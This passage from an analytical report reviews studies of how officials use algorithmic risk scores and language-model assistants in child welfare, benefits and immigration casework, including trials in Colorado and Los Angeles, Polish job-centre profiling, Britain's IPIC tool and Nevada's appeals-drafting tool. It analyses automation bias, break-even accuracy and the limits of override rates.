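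The researchers measured harm with an index of six kinds of hospital visit, such as those for injuries or exposure to drugs. Access to the score reduced the index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, although this result was just short of significance at the 5% level (p = 0.068). When workers tried to see the score but the system was temporarily unavailable, the children fared about as well as those in the control group, which supports the view that the score itself caused the reduction.

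The workers achieved this by making better choices within each group about which families to investigate, not by simply following the score. They investigated the same share of families overall as before, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score drew their attention to other information, such as recent changes in a family. From these data, Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This estimate comes from a simulation, because the law did not allow the researchers to test decisions made without people.

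The trial also provides some evidence against selective adherence. Without the score, teams investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other low-risk children, but the rates were similar when teams had the score. Only 170 children in the sample were Black, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. The health results are also limited, because the researchers had registered the six kinds of hospital visit as outcomes in advance but not the combined index, and they found no significant change in new reports to the agency or removals from home.

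Even so, the trial is strong evidence against the claim that people can't use algorithmic advice well. It is weaker evidence against Green's policy, because he asks agencies to test their oversight before relying on it, and this agency had its arrangement tested. The trial also didn't measure whether workers recognised wrong scores, so they may have improved their decisions without being good at detecting the algorithm's errors.

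The team worked under favourable conditions that many offices would have to recreate. Its members heard the full allegation before anyone looked up the score, then discussed the case until everyone agreed. Their training had included examples of cases that a score should not settle, such as a clear allegation of sexual abuse about a child whose score was low because the child had no history. An official working through a queue alone does not have that discussion, and often has not had that training.

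The workers also knew about the new allegation, which the score did not take into account because it relied mainly on the family's past contact with the agency. *How do human child welfare workers respond to machine generated risk scores* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) found that caseworkers likewise justified departing from scores by pointing to the algorithm's emphasis on history and its lack of context. Such reasons can be excuses, but the Colorado results suggest they are sometimes correct. An official who works from a tool's summary of a claimant's file has no such built-in advantage, because the tool has already processed the same papers.

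## Randomised trials of language-model assistants with caseworkers

A language-model assistant produces prose that an official can adopt word for word, such as an answer about the rules or a draft letter, whereas a risk score gives the official one number to interpret. Two randomised trials have tested such assistants with people whose job is handling benefit cases. In Los Angeles, researchers controlled how often the tool was right and counted how many questions caseworkers answered correctly. In Colorado, unemployment adjudicators used a working tool to draft questions, and quality reviewers compared the drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

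### Forty-five questions about food assistance

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026, *LLMs in social services*) recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations between May and July 2025 for the Los Angeles trial. These caseworkers help people apply for benefits but do not decide claims. They had about four years' experience on average. Many have to know a dozen or more programmes, so they are less specialised than the state officials who decide food-assistance cases.

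Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions on CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. The researchers took the topics from mistakes that reviewers had found in state agencies' SNAP decisions. GPT-4 drafted the questions, and at least two quality-control experts confirmed each answer. A card above each question listed five facts about an invented client, including age and disability status. One question was whether the client could deduct the cost of travel to a medical appointment. Only clients who were over 60 or had a legally recognised disability could do so.

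Thirty-one caseworkers, chosen at random, saw no suggestions. The other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion with every question. The researchers had prepared these suggestions in advance but displayed them gradually, as if a model were typing them. To prepare them, they had language models answer each question many times, then worked with SNAP experts to pick the most helpful right answer and, for some questions, the most plausible wrong one. Each of the 94 saw between 0 and 21 wrong suggestions, which set the tool's accuracy at one of ten levels from 53% to 100%. The trial therefore measures how people respond to a tool of a given accuracy, so its results should date more slowly than those of a test of one model.

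The table groups the ten levels into three bands, as Gosciak and colleagues do. The tool's average accuracy in each band is calculated from the number of caseworkers at each level.

| Suggestions | Caseworkers | Tool's average accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy | Gap between tool and caseworkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | | 49.0% | |
| 53% to 73% right | 26 | 63% | 57.1% | 6 points |
| 80% to 93% right | 17 | 87% | 73.2% | 13 points |
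| 96% to 100% right | 51 | 98% | 76.3% | 22 points |

The weakest band of suggestions raised caseworkers' scores by 8 percentage points, and the best raised them by 27. The questions were hard. Unaided caseworkers got about half right, where guessing would have scored 20% to 25%. Caseworkers took about as long with the suggestions as without them, a median of about 37 seconds per question compared with 38.

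### Why caseworkers did worse than the tool

In every band, caseworkers would have scored higher by always copying the tool's answer. Between the middle and top bands, the tool improved by 11 points and caseworkers improved by 3, a difference for caseworkers that could be due to chance. Gosciak and colleagues call this widening gap the "AI underreliance plateau", because caseworkers' performance levels off below the tool's. On hard questions, caseworkers whose suggestions from the tool were all correct got only 65% right.

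The main cause seems to be that caseworkers accepted suggestions at about the same rate whatever the tool's quality. They reported using about 70% of suggestions, and the researchers found no significant difference in agreement between good and bad tools. If people answer correctly on about three-quarters of the questions where the suggestion is right, even a perfect tool can only bring their accuracy to three-quarters. The gap between the tool's accuracy and theirs therefore widens as the tool improves, even if they are no more sceptical of it.

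This also casts doubt on the word "plateau". In the researchers' regressions, a straight line relating caseworkers' scores to the tool's accuracy explains slightly more of the variation than the three bands do (45% compared with 43%). On that line, each extra point of tool accuracy adds 0.57 points to the caseworkers' score. It is unclear from the data whether caseworkers' gains stop near the top or are smaller than the tool's throughout, partly because only 17 people were in the middle band. Either way, an agency that buys a more accurate tool should expect only part of the improvement to appear in its staff's answers.

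Gosciak and colleagues attribute the unused suggestions to a lack of trust. Inattention is a less likely explanation, although 37% of participants failed a difficult attention check. Those who passed scored 76.6% with the best tools, almost the same as the whole group. Caseworkers who thought the suggestions were more accurate also scored higher, which is consistent with a lack of trust. But the researchers did not vary trust experimentally, and some caseworkers may have left suggestions unused because they felt sure of a wrong answer.

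The caseworkers also judged their tool's accuracy poorly. On average they thought 76% of the suggestions were right, and their estimates had a correlation of only 0.04 with the true accuracy. More than half of them saw tools that were between 96% and 100% accurate, so there was less variation to detect than the full range of accuracies implies. Still, a correlation this low gives an agency little reason to rely on its staff's impressions of a tool's accuracy.

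One proposed remedy is to show the policy text behind each answer. The trial's suggestions included no quotations, although the chatbot that inspired it, built by an American company, does quote its sources, according to Nava PBC's *Assistive Chatbot*. Quotations might help caseworkers accept right answers and reject wrong ones, whereas urging them to trust the tool would make them accept more of both. Gosciak and colleagues are studying whether citations improve accuracy, and they note that caseworkers may not have time to check them.

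### How accurate a tool must be to help

To measure the harm from wrong suggestions, the researchers compared answers to the 35 questions for which at least some caseworkers had seen one. On the four easy questions, unaided caseworkers were right 75% of the time, but those who saw a wrong suggestion were right only 29.7% of the time. Wrong suggestions therefore led to about 45 more wrong answers per 100. Participants in the Dutch school-board experiments had contrary evidence in front of them and mostly ignored a bad score, whereas these caseworkers had only their own knowledge to check a suggestion against and often accepted a wrong one.

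These figures also allow an estimate of how accurate a tool must be to do more good than harm, though the calculation is not in the paper. Let *u* be caseworkers' accuracy unaided, *r* their accuracy with a right suggestion and *w* with a wrong one. If a tool is right a share *a* of the time, their accuracy should be *ar* + (1 − *a*)*w*, which equals *u* when *a* = (*u* − *w*) / (*r* − *w*). For easy questions, this break-even point is (75 − 29.7) / (85.4 − 29.7), or about 81%.

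| Questions | Number | Unaided | With a right suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | Accuracy at which the tool breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium | 11 | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard | 20 | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |
| All | 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |

A tool that is right only one time in five would still slightly improve caseworkers' answers to hard questions, because without help they did no better than guessing. But a tool that is right three times in four would make their answers to easy questions worse. To help, a tool has to be accurate enough at each level of difficulty, and an overall benchmark score won't show whether it is.

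The calculation assumes that a tool's overall accuracy does not change how people respond to a right or wrong suggestion. The steady agreement rates support that assumption within a 45-question test. But over months of use, staff might learn to distrust a poor tool, which would lower the threshold, or stop checking a good one, which would raise it.

The researchers labelled most of the questions easy, medium or hard after the trial, according to how the unaided group had done. Some questions will have counted as easy partly because a few unaided caseworkers happened to get them right. The 75% is therefore probably too high and the 22.4% too low, which would make the two thresholds look further apart than they are. If unaided accuracy on the easy questions were 70%, for example, the threshold would fall from 81% to 72%. The 81% is a rough guide at best, because there were only four easy questions.

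The researchers' regression line implies that suggestions stop helping when the tool's accuracy falls to about 48%, just below the lowest level they tested. This is a partial check on the 36% in the table. The regression figure should be higher because it covers all 45 questions, and the 35 in the table are harder than average.

Nava's chatbot answered 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 76% when the researchers asked them without answer options, which is closer to how a caseworker would use it. It would clearly help on hard questions. Gosciak and colleagues do not report its accuracy on easy questions alone, so it is unclear whether it would help on those. Officials who decide SNAP claims have more training in the programme than these caseworkers, so they would find more questions easy, and a tool would probably need to be more accurate to help them.

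Gosciak and colleagues conclude that caseworkers' failure to use correct suggestions is a much larger problem than incorrect suggestions, which is true for hard questions. With a tool that is right 80% of the time, caseworkers would lose about 26 points by not making full use of its correct answers, and its incorrect answers would put them about 2 points below their unaided score. On easy questions the two losses are much closer, at about 12 and 9 points. The losses also affect clients differently. A client whose caseworker ignores a correct suggestion is often no worse off than without the tool, but a client whose caseworker follows an incorrect one may lose a correct answer they would otherwise have received.

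The researchers suggest that caseworkers perhaps should not use a chatbot for the most consequential questions, such as those about eligibility. The break-even figures instead support deciding by how well staff already answer a question. A tool has most to offer on consequential questions that staff usually get wrong, provided that somebody checks its answers against the policy. The case for keeping it away is stronger for questions that staff already answer well.

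Caseworkers also did worse on the four questions where a fact about the client changed the answer, as age and disability did for the travel costs. Unaided caseworkers got 33.1% of these right, compared with 50.6% of the others. Caseworkers given a wrong suggestion got 6.9% of these right. Four questions are too few to support a general rule, but Carol Brandt's claim also depends on such a fact, namely whether she first asked for other work. In the trial the deciding fact was always on the card, whereas in a real claim it may be missing.

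### The chatbot in use

Nava also ran a 14-week pilot of its chatbot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. The company's summary of the results is *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, who include Nava staff and several of the researchers who ran the trial. A third of the trial's participants had also taken part in the pilot.

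About 65% of the caseworkers with access used the chatbot, sending it an average of 14 prompts each, or roughly one a week. Use declined over time and was higher at sites that process clients quickly than at those that work with the same people for months. The pilot produced some evidence that the chatbot made it easier for caseworkers to learn the rules, but Chen and colleagues call it inconclusive because the sample was small and few people answered the final survey. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a short summary of the same report, nevertheless presents this effect as a finding.

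Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) reports that some caseworkers did not use the chatbot because they checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot it existed. Others thought they already knew the answer or preferred official websites. Some feared that the rules it gave were out of date and wanted to see when each answer had last been updated. The chatbot also could not list local shelters or hotlines. Caseworkers who used it valued its speed and the sources it showed.

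Every question in the trial came with a suggestion, and wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions. Caseworkers who consult a chatbot only when they don't know the answer would not see wrong suggestions on questions they find easy. The trial may therefore overstate the harm from a chatbot that staff choose to open, while still being a fair guide to one that displays its answer automatically. But some caseworkers used Nava's chatbot to double-check steps they were about to recommend, and a wrong answer could then lead them to abandon a correct step.

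Satisfaction was mixed. The chatbot had a Net Promoter Score of 11, which is the percentage of users who would recommend it minus the percentage who are unenthusiastic. Of its users, 40% would recommend it, so about 29% were unenthusiastic.

Chen and colleagues' main claim is that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%. This appears to be a relative increase, because the trial's average gain was 21 percentage points from a base of 49%. The figure comes from a multiple-choice test with prepared suggestions, not from advice that caseworkers gave clients during the pilot. On the trial's sets of 45 questions, Nava's chatbot would have scored between 76% and 82%. For a tool of that accuracy, the regression line gives a gain of about 16 to 19 points, or a relative gain of 32% to 39%. The published figure is therefore slightly high as an estimate of the chatbot's effect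 on this test.

### Drafting questions in Colorado

In Colorado, Magesh and colleagues tested their drafting tool, which suggests questions for an adjudicator to put to the claimant or employer. The researchers sampled 200 past claims from people who had quit their jobs, and eight adjudicators drafted questionnaires for them as if the claims were new. Each adjudicator handled ten claims a week and used the model every other week. The researchers assigned each claim to four adjudicators, two with the model and two without, and collected 788 drafts.

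This design suits a small group because it let the researchers compare each adjudicator's work with and without the model. Adjudicators differ a lot, so a trial that gave the model to four and withheld it from the other four could easily have measured the differences between the people rather than the model's effect.

All eight adjudicators in the Colorado trial rated the tool as somewhat or very useful, and six said they would use it regularly. Half believed it saved them time, but the software's timings showed an average saving of 4 seconds per draft (p = 0.8). With so few people the estimate is imprecise, and the p-value implies a saving of half a minute would also fit the data. The model may have sped up some of the simplest claims, but on complex ones adjudicators spent the time they gained editing the draft. Britain's pilots relied mostly on staff estimates of time saved, and the Colorado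 result shows how far such estimates can differ from recorded times.

Adjudicators sent follow-up questions for 87% of claims both with and without the model. This eases the worry that an easy drafting tool would lead officials to send claimants needless questionnaires. However, the questionnaires were slightly longer with the model, averaging 4.3 questions instead of 3.8.

Six members of the department's quality-assurance team and senior management then compared drafts in pairs, without knowing where they came from, and judged which would be better to send to a real person. Some pairs included the questionnaire the department had originally sent, or a draft by the model that no adjudicator had edited.

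| Comparison | Pairs | What the reviewers preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator with the model, or adjudicator alone | 750 | No clear preference (p = 0.37) |
| Model alone, or the original questionnaire | 90 | Model 54%, original 31%, equal 14% (p = 0.1) |
| Adjudicator alone, or the original questionnaire | 105 | Adjudicator 56%, original 26% (p = 0.001) |
| Adjudicator with the model, or model alone | 202 | Adjudicator with the model (p < 0.001) |

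The model alone tended to do better than the department's historical questionnaires, but it did not improve the work of adjudicators who used it. Magesh and colleagues write that the model "significantly outperformed" the historical questionnaires, but a p-value of 0.1 from 90 pairs falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance. There is much stronger evidence that the adjudicators' unaided drafts were better than the historical questionnaires.

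### Three explanations for the missing improvement

Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations, each of which would make the unaided drafts unusually good and leave the model less to improve. The eight adjudicators may have been more expert than the department's average. They may have worked better because they had no backlog and could see the claimant's and employer's accounts together on one screen. Or they may have taken more care because they knew researchers were studying them (the Hawthorne effect). All three explanations are consistent with the reviewers' preference for the unaided drafts over the originals.

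Expertise probably explains some of the result, because managers helped to choose the participants and the paper describes them as relatively experienced. But it cannot apply equally to all eight, since two of them wrote clearly weaker unaided drafts than the others. Participants wrote both the aided and the unaided drafts in the researchers' new interface, so the trial measured what the model added to that interface. An agency that replaced its old case system with the whole product might see a larger benefit. A Hawthorne effect would probably fade as the adjudicators got used to the trial. Comparing the early weeks with the later ones might have revealed this, but the paper does not report doing so.

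A better test would have reviewers rate questionnaires that the same eight people wrote before the trial. If those were as good as the trial drafts, expertise would be the likely explanation, but if they were worse, the cause would be the working conditions or the researchers' attention. The existing comparisons can't distinguish between these explanations because the researchers excluded every claim that any of the eight had originally handled.

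Reviewers also preferred the adjudicators' unaided drafts to the model's unedited ones. The model was thus probably better than the department's usual questionnaires but worse than these eight people in these conditions. This makes the result less puzzling, because a tool may add little when its user is already better at the task. The reviewers' preference is hard to reconcile with Magesh and colleagues' suggestion that the model performs similarly to an experienced adjudicator working in ideal conditions.

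Reviewers may also have preferred the model's questions to the originals partly because they were better written. The researchers trained the model on 46,000 examples from adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced. Before training, they had a larger model correct the grammar of these questions and make them more specific. This editing would not explain why reviewers also preferred the unaided adjudicators' questions to the originals.

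The department required all claimants' data to stay inside its own secure computing environment, so the researchers used a small model that is now old, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, released in 2024. Agencies with the same privacy rules can now run much stronger models on their own computers. These might produce drafts that need less editing, so the 4-second saving is not a reliable forecast for current tools. The trial's warning about user satisfaction is likely to stay relevant for longer, because all eight adjudicators found the tool useful even though it had no measurable effect on their average speed or quality.

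### Who benefited, and what editing shows

Only the two adjudicators with the weaker unaided drafts said the model "often" helped them find new topics. They asked 1.1 more questions on average when they used it, reviewers strongly preferred their aided drafts, and the gap between them and their colleagues disappeared. Magesh and colleagues conclude that such tools may make decisions more consistent and help less experienced staff.

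More consistency would be valuable, because the outcome of a claim should not depend on which official receives it. But this evidence comes from two people, whom the researchers grouped by how helpful they said the tool was in a survey taken after they had used it. The researchers did not group them by experience, so the evidence doesn't show that novices benefit. It is consistent with the Los Angeles trial, where correct suggestions helped most on questions that caseworkers could not answer alone.

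The researchers also looked for signs that adjudicators relied on the model too much or too little. Adjudicators sent its draft unchanged 22% of the time and discarded it almost entirely only 1% of the time. Reviewers judged that the adjudicators' edits improved the drafts. Magesh and colleagues interpret this as a lack of evidence for automation bias, and it is good evidence that these officials were not just approving whatever the model wrote.

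The study is weaker evidence on errors of omission. It measured editing by comparing short runs of text in the draft and the final version, which shows how much the wording changed. An official handling Brandt's claim could reword every question about her shoulder and still not ask whether she had sought other work, because the draft never raised it. The researchers did not plant such gaps to see who would fill them. The Los Angeles trial included planted errors, and people who would otherwise have known the answer often missed them.

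### From a better draft to a better decision

Neither trial followed a tool's output through to a decision on someone's benefits. The Colorado claims were already closed, so no claimant or employer received the new questionnaires. The extra half-question might have brought out a decisive fact, or only given the claimant more to fill in. Magesh and colleagues recommend measuring rounds of questions, time to a determination and the rate of appeals once a tool is in live use. Appeals alone would miss wrong denials that claimants do not challenge, so a live trial should also have a second official decide some of the claims from the full file.

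In the Los Angeles trial, caseworkers received the relevant facts on a card and chose from a list of answers. In an office, they would have to get those facts from the client and recognise which ones matter. Their mistakes would also be harder to trace than an official's, because if a nonprofit caseworker wrongly tells a client that she does not qualify, she may never apply, and there will be no official decision to review.

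Neither trial tested the effect of a heavy workload either. The Colorado adjudicators had ten trial claims a week, with no backlog. Magesh and colleagues expect the model to be most valuable when claims surge and a department has to hire inexperienced staff quickly, and the results for the two weaker drafters give some support to that idea. But in a surge, officials would also have less time for the editing that improved the model's drafts, and they may send many more than 22% of them unchanged.

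## What happens to human review when tools are in daily use

Officials who use a tool every day usually have a backlog, unlike the adjudicators in the Colorado trial. They also usually have a supervisor and settled habits. Studies of these officials lack the controls of an experiment, and researchers seldom know which of the tool's outputs were wrong. But the studies can show how an office's rules and workload affect whether officials accept or change an output. Polish job-centre clerks almost never changed one, while hotline workers in an American county often departed from scores that a software fault had distorted.

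### Three profiles in Poland

In 2014 Poland introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, a study of the values built into the system, says staff used it for everyone who was out of work. Clerks conducted a computer-based interview with fixed answers, and the software calculated a score. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society. Profile I covered 2% of the unemployed, profile II 65% and profile III 33%.

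Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling excluded many of the people it sorted from employment programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal.

The labour ministry intended the profile as advice, and the software let clerks accept or refuse each result. But the ministry also wanted job centres to decide cases more uniformly, and every refusal made decisions less uniform. According to *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based group that monitors automated systems, early statistics indicated that clerks overrode just under 1 result in 100. Most lacked the time to consider each decision in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned it.

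When clerks are short of time, they accept the software's profile by default. A clerk who doubts it has to ask more questions and work out a better one while the next person waits. Fear of blame has a similar effect even when there is time. A clerk who accepts a bad profile can partly blame the software, but one who changes a profile and turns out to be wrong has to answer for it alone. A cautious clerk might therefore accept a profile even when it seems more likely to be wrong than right.

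The override figure is limited evidence. It dates from early in the system's life, and HIIG notes that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. It could also understate how much discretion clerks used, because a clerk who foresaw a bad result could have picked a different answer from the 22 available during the interview, and the software would have recorded the profile as accepted.

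Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights organisation, studied the system using statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people. It called for a right to appeal against the profile. That right would also have helped with the problem of blame, because accepting the profile would no longer have been the safe choice for clerks if claimants could challenge it. The Polish government later decided to scrap the system.

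### A reason to reject, none to accept

Britain's Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) in immigration enforcement. It applies written rules to include or exclude records, and lists cases in order of priority with a suggested next action for each. A member of staff accepts or rejects each suggestion. The Home Office says it has not trained the tool on data, so IPIC is closer to a filter than to a language model.

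The dispute is about how freely staff can reject a tool's suggestions. Privacy International (2024), a British campaigning charity, obtained internal documents after a year of freedom-of-information requests. In *Automating the hostile environment*, it reported that officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. It asked what would stop officials with targets and backlogs from accepting suggestions because that was less work.

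The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) *Decision notice* (2024) describes the Home Office's response to a complaint about information it had withheld on IPIC. The Home Office said it encourages staff to reject unsuitable suggestions and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. It also said an acceptance has no effect until someone enters the action in the main casework system. The ICO reviewed the withheld material and accepted this explanation.

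These answers deal with pressure from managers, but rejecting a suggestion would take extra effort even without that pressure. If an official considers 60 suggestions a day, rejects one in ten and needs three minutes to write each reason, the rejections add 18 minutes to the day. An official who is sure that a suggestion is wrong will probably write the reason anyway, so doubtful cases are the most likely to pass. The second step in the casework system helps only if the official reconsiders the case at that point rather than copying the suggestion from the list.

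Written reasons for rejections are still useful because they help managers find faulty rules. The Home Office could keep that benefit and reduce the imbalance by also asking for reasons for a random sample of acceptances.

Privacy International and the Home Office also disagree about what IPIC covers. The charity says training materials refer to suggestions on bail conditions, removals and the EU Settlement Scheme, which covers EU citizens who lived in Britain before Brexit. The Home Office says the tool only recommends which case a caseworker should take next, never whether to grant or refuse an application or bail. The ICO agreed with the Home Office, but it was deciding what the department could withhold and did not observe anyone using the tool.

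Even on the Home Office's account, officials can reject only the suggestions that appear on the list. If a rule wrongly excludes someone whose case is ready to close, officials receive no suggestion about that case, and the person may wait longer. Officials can also miss errors caused by wrong data. Privacy International says that thousands of people have had incorrect names, photographs or immigration status in the department's records. If IPIC uses a wrong status and the official checks its suggestion against the same record, the suggestion will look correct.

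Privacy International filed its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* in August 2025, asking the ICO to act on IPIC and a second tool, which concerns electronic monitoring. It published redacted IPIC manuals for caseworkers and managers alongside the complaint. The manuals can show what the screens require officials to do, but not how often officials reject a suggestion.

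### Draft rulings in Nevada

Nevada's tool is for appeals, which exist to correct earlier mistakes. A referee hears the claimant and the employer, then writes a ruling. In 2024, Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* described the plan for a retrieval tool built on Google's software. It would analyse the hearing transcript and documents, search a database of Nevada unemployment law and past appeals, and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. The referee would sign the draft ruling or revise it.

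Publicity for the tool came well before its use. In May, Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) described it as if it were already in operation and credited it with helping to clear the backlog of appeals. In June, CDO Magazine's *Nevada Uses AI to Slash Unemployment Claims Backlog* (2025) reported 99.99% accuracy and a 30-fold increase in review speed. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the state employment department's award entry for the project, claims that the tool cut turnaround by up to 75% and significantly improved consistency.

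But in March 2026 the department was still testing the tool on old appeals, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. Disappointing accuracy had delayed the launch, but the department expected to start using the tool within weeks. By September it had begun using the technology to help with appeals, Lyle (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI*.

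The 2025 figures therefore probably describe tests or expectations. The backlog claim is weaker still, because Gizmodo reported in 2024, before the planned launch, that the department had already cut the backlog from more than 40,000 appeals to fewer than 5,000.

The accuracy claim is also implausible. A tool that is 99.99% accurate makes one error in 10,000 rulings, and the department would need about 30,000 consecutive error-free rulings to show that with 95% confidence. The department's contract with Google required only 90% accuracy, with state workers judging whether each ruling was correct. At that level, one draft in ten would be wrong before a referee looked at it.

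How many of those errors referees catch depends partly on how long they spend checking. The Nevada Independent reported in 2024 that a ruling took three hours on average without the tool. A 30-fold increase in speed would cut that to six minutes and a 75% reduction would cut it to 45, which would mean very different kinds of review. Carl Stanfield, who runs the department's information technology, told Route Fifty that the tool took two minutes to produce a decision and the referee took another three to five to check it. The department later estimated five minutes for the draft and 10 to 30 for human review, or 15 to 35 minutes in total. That would save a lot of time on a complicated ruling but none on a simple one that used to take ten minutes.

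Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the department would get its time savings only if the review was very cursory. That goes a little too far, because a referee who already knows the answer can still save hours of typing. Stanfield also fairly points out that the referees attended the hearing and know what they are looking for. But he said a hearing can last five hours, and nobody can compare a draft's findings with that much testimony in five minutes, so the referee would be checking the draft against memory.

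In tests, the tool did not gather information from all the documents in an appeal. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said the department had fixed this fault. A referee relying on memory might notice that a letter the parties argued over was missing, but could easily overlook a missing payslip that nobody mentioned at the hearing. If a ruling is based on incomplete or invented facts, the claimant may also find it hard to undo. A lawyer at Nevada Legal Services told Gizmodo that a district court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's on questions of fact.

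The tests also produced rulings that relied on the wrong Nevada law, an error Sewell said the department had fixed too. Referees are well placed to catch such errors now because they have researched the law themselves for years. Stanfield expects that they "won't have to research law as intensively" and that the tool will find provisions they have never seen. The department also promotes the tool as a way to train new staff. Someone who learns the job by checking drafts may recognise a persuasive citation without knowing which other provisions could have applied. This loss of skill is still a prediction, since nobody has measured it in Nevada. The department could test for it by asking referees to write some rulings without the tool each year.

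Departing from a draft also has consequences for the referee. In the plan that Gizmodo described, the department would investigate whenever a referee disagreed with the tool. That could reveal faults in the tool, but it would also draw attention only to the referees who disagreed. Polish clerks feared something similar. The department could offset this effect by also investigating some cases in which referees agreed with the tool.

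Dina Neal, a state senator who wants an oversight law in 2027, said in September 2026 that nobody had reviewed cases in which the system failed or automation bias may have occurred. The department originally planned a committee that would meet quarterly to look for invented content and bias. The committee could find faults in the drafts, but it would also have to examine what the referees did with those drafts to find automation bias.

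### Officials who departed from the tool

Officials who use algorithmic tools do not always defer to them. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed officials who deal directly with the public about how they use such tools. Most often, they combined the tool with their own judgment, which Snow calls "artificing". The next most common response was to ignore the tool, and they rarely deferred to it.

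Interviews are a weak way to detect deference, because officials who defer without noticing will sincerely say they used their judgment. The officials in the Home Office's asylum pilot may have done this. Snow's finding that some officials ignored the tool is harder to dismiss, since employees have little reason to falsely claim they ignored a tool their employer gave them.

Snow also identified five conditions that appeared to influence how people used a tool: whether they understood it, how they regarded human judgment, whether they saw value in the tool, whether they could modify it and whether it matched their expectations. An agency can change several of these, including whether staff can modify the tool. Polish clerks had to work with fixed questions and answers.

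Better evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an accident let researchers see what officials did with wrong output. Workers on the county's child-protection hotline decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20. For each child in a report, one model estimates the chance of placement outside the home and another estimates the chance of a further report. The screen shows the highest score from either model for any child. If any child scores 18 or more for placement, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

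The county later discovered that some of its database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the screen had sometimes shown the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) compared the scores workers saw with the scores the models should have produced. Workers' decisions had moved closer to the scores after the county introduced the tool, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a wrong score. When the score was too low, they generally still sent the report for investigation if it needed one.

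The workers had good grounds to disagree with the score because they had information from the call that it did not include, and they could check the county's records themselves. A Polish clerk could question the person across the desk but may have had little else to challenge the profile with. The child-protection teams in the Colorado trial had the same advantage as the workers, and so does a referee who has just heard an appeal, at least for a while.

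The result has limits. Most of the distorted scores differed only slightly from what the models should have produced, and a distorted score was not necessarily wrong about the child. The affected families probably also differed from the others, since a query can wrongly return zero only for a family that has records to count. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) had published a first analysis of the same fault. The later one uses regressions to make the comparison more robust, but regressions can adjust only for differences that are recorded in the data.

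Fogliato and colleagues found a slight automation bias for reports that workers could not close without a supervisor's approval. The same workers used the same tool for other reports, but closing these took an extra step that investigating them did not, much as Privacy International describes in IPIC. The extra step may not fully explain the bias, because these reports also had the highest placement scores, and a worker might hesitate to close one even without the rule. The county had a defensible reason for the imbalance. Wrongly closing a report can leave a child in danger, whereas a needless investigation is distressing but usually less harmful. An agency may decide to make one kind of override harder, but it should then expect officials to accept more of the mistakes those overrides would correct.

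The study also found that introducing the tool did not change the racial and socioeconomic gaps in who was investigated. The gaps were substantially smaller than they would have been if the county had followed the algorithm alone, because workers took other factors into account.

### What an override rate leaves open

Agencies can collect override rates cheaply, and a rate as low as Poland's looks like proof that officials approve whatever the software produces. It might be. But the same rate would result from attentive officials using a tool that was nearly always right. An override rate *o* combines three other quantities:

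*o* = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *n*

Here *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that officials override, and *n* the share of right outputs that they override. An agency that knows only *o* can't work out the other three. The table shows what different values would mean for 1,000 cases in which the official either accepts or overrides the tool's output.

| Situation | Wrong outputs | Overrides | Errors caught | Errors accepted | Right outputs reversed |
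|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool is never wrong | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Officials catch every error | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Every override is justified, but most errors pass | 90 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 0 |
| Officials override at random | 90 | 10 | About 1 | About 89 | About 9 |
| Officials override at random, but more often | 90 | 300 | 27 | 63 | 273 |

The first four rows have the same override rate, 1%. If the tool is wrong in 9% of cases, officials who override 1% accept errors in at least 8% of cases, even if every override is justified. If the tool is never wrong, every override is needless. The Polish figure could fit any of these rows because it comes without an error rate for the profiles.

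A high override rate is no more reassuring by itself. In the last row, officials depart from the tool in nearly a third of cases, but they reverse ten correct outputs for every error they catch. An agency that set a minimum override rate to prove that its staff were using their own judgment could easily produce this result.

Override rates are even harder to interpret when the tool drafts text. A Nevada referee who corrects a name and signs has edited the draft but accepted its result. If the department counted every edit as an override, its rate would be high even if no referee ever changed an outcome. A summary such as Carol Brandt's contains no recommendation to override, but the outcome may still depend on what it omits.

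### Measuring the review itself

The most direct improvement is to measure the override rate separately for cases where the tool was right and cases where it was wrong, as the Allegheny researchers could do because of the fault. An agency can do this without a fault by asking experienced staff to recheck all the overrides and a random sample of the acceptances, using the full file.

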